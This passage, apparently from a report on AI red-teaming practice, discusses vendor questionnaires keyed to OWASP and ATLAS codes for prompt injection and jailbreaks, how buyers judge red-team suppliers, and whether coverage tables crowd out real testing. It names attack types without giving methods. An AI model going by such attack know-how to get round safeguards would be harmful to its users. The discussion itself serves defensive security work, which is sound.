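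A template from GLACIS labels questions with identifiers from the guides. One question, marked LLM01, asks how a supplier defends against direct and indirect prompt injection. The suggested evidence is documentation of input checks and filtering rules, so a supplier could answer without having tested anything. The next question, on jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety limits), has an ATLAS code and asks for a red-team report or test results. The identifiers only show a question's subject, so whether the supplier has to test depends on the evidence requested.

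This is a vendor's template, and there is little evidence that real tenders require mapping to a guide. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026, is more informative about what a careful buyer might demand. It is meant to help buyers tell meaningful attack testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" services.

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes the signs of good and bad suppliers. Good suppliers can repeat their multi-turn tests, discover new weaknesses, have people verify severe findings, and explain what a technical failure would mean for the business. Bad ones may present stock jailbreaks as original work or claim complete coverage. Scores that nobody can reproduce, or whose severity calculation is hidden, are also warning signs. Help Net Security doesn't list guide identifiers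 among the signs of quality, and a supplier could provide them while showing every bad sign.

The German testing firm usd (2026) considers the criteria solid but too general. It objects to OWASP's division between simple and advanced systems because a supposedly simple chatbot can handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also thinks the criteria overemphasise automated tools and neglect the web interfaces and other software around the model. The firm prefers threat modelling, a service it sells, to "mere checklists". Its point about the surrounding software is still a good one, given how many web faults Cobalt found in LLM applications.

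### Does citing guides take time away from testing?

References are useful largely because they help testers communicate with clients and auditors. NVIDIA says that using a single framework to assess machine-learning systems gives stakeholders an overview and helps set expectations about an assessment. It was describing its own framework, so a firm could get the same benefit within one company by using its own categories. A public guide becomes more useful when the readers work for different organisations. Arbour's *NIST AI RMF Use Case Profile* (2026) presents his testing firm's work to outside readers by mapping its findings to NIST's framework, OWASP's list and ATLAS.

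References may also help a security team get money for repairs. A manager who doesn't understand an injected image link may recognise the first entry on a well-known list. No known study has tested this by comparing repair rates for findings with and without references. A reference to a binding rule is probably more persuasive, because the company may face consequences for ignoring it. PCI DSS guidance, for instance, says companies should address any weakness that indicates an unmet requirement. For other findings, the business impact, which vendors should explain under OWASP's criteria, may matter more than a code.

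The drawback of references is that testers may spend their time on what will look good in the report. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the related example of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks help the team test the building's locks but could spoil an attempt to talk its way past employees. If the team's methods don't match the bank's priorities, the results can give the bank a false sense of security. A coverage table could have the same effect if testers concentrate on its ten rows when the client's greatest risk comes from a combination of faults that no row describes.

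The time required depends on what the client asks for. Labeling eight findings at ten minutes each takes 80 minutes, or about 3% of a 40-hour engagement. But if the client insists on at least three hours of testing for each of the ten OWASP entries, the testing takes at least 30 hours. With four more hours for exploration and planning and six for the report, the tester has no time left to pursue an unexpected lead.

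No known evidence shows that using guides for reporting has displaced testing in an LLM engagement. In the public reports, it mostly accompanies testing. Abacus Group's tester, for example, labelled every finding but also adapted attacks to the assistant's responses. The labels didn't ensure coverage, since the report describes no test of insecure output handling. The WhatsApp reviews, which had far more time than most, were extensive without OWASP labels.

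Ren and colleagues provide the closest evidence of displacement. They saw companies test only for what a regulator penalised, but their work dealt mainly with harmful content.

Researchers could study how a compulsory coverage table affects testing by comparing test logs from similar engagements with and without one. They could count the hours spent on exploration and the serious findings that the table doesn't cover. Delivered reports alone can't show the effect, because they seldom mention the attacks that a tester would have tried with more time.
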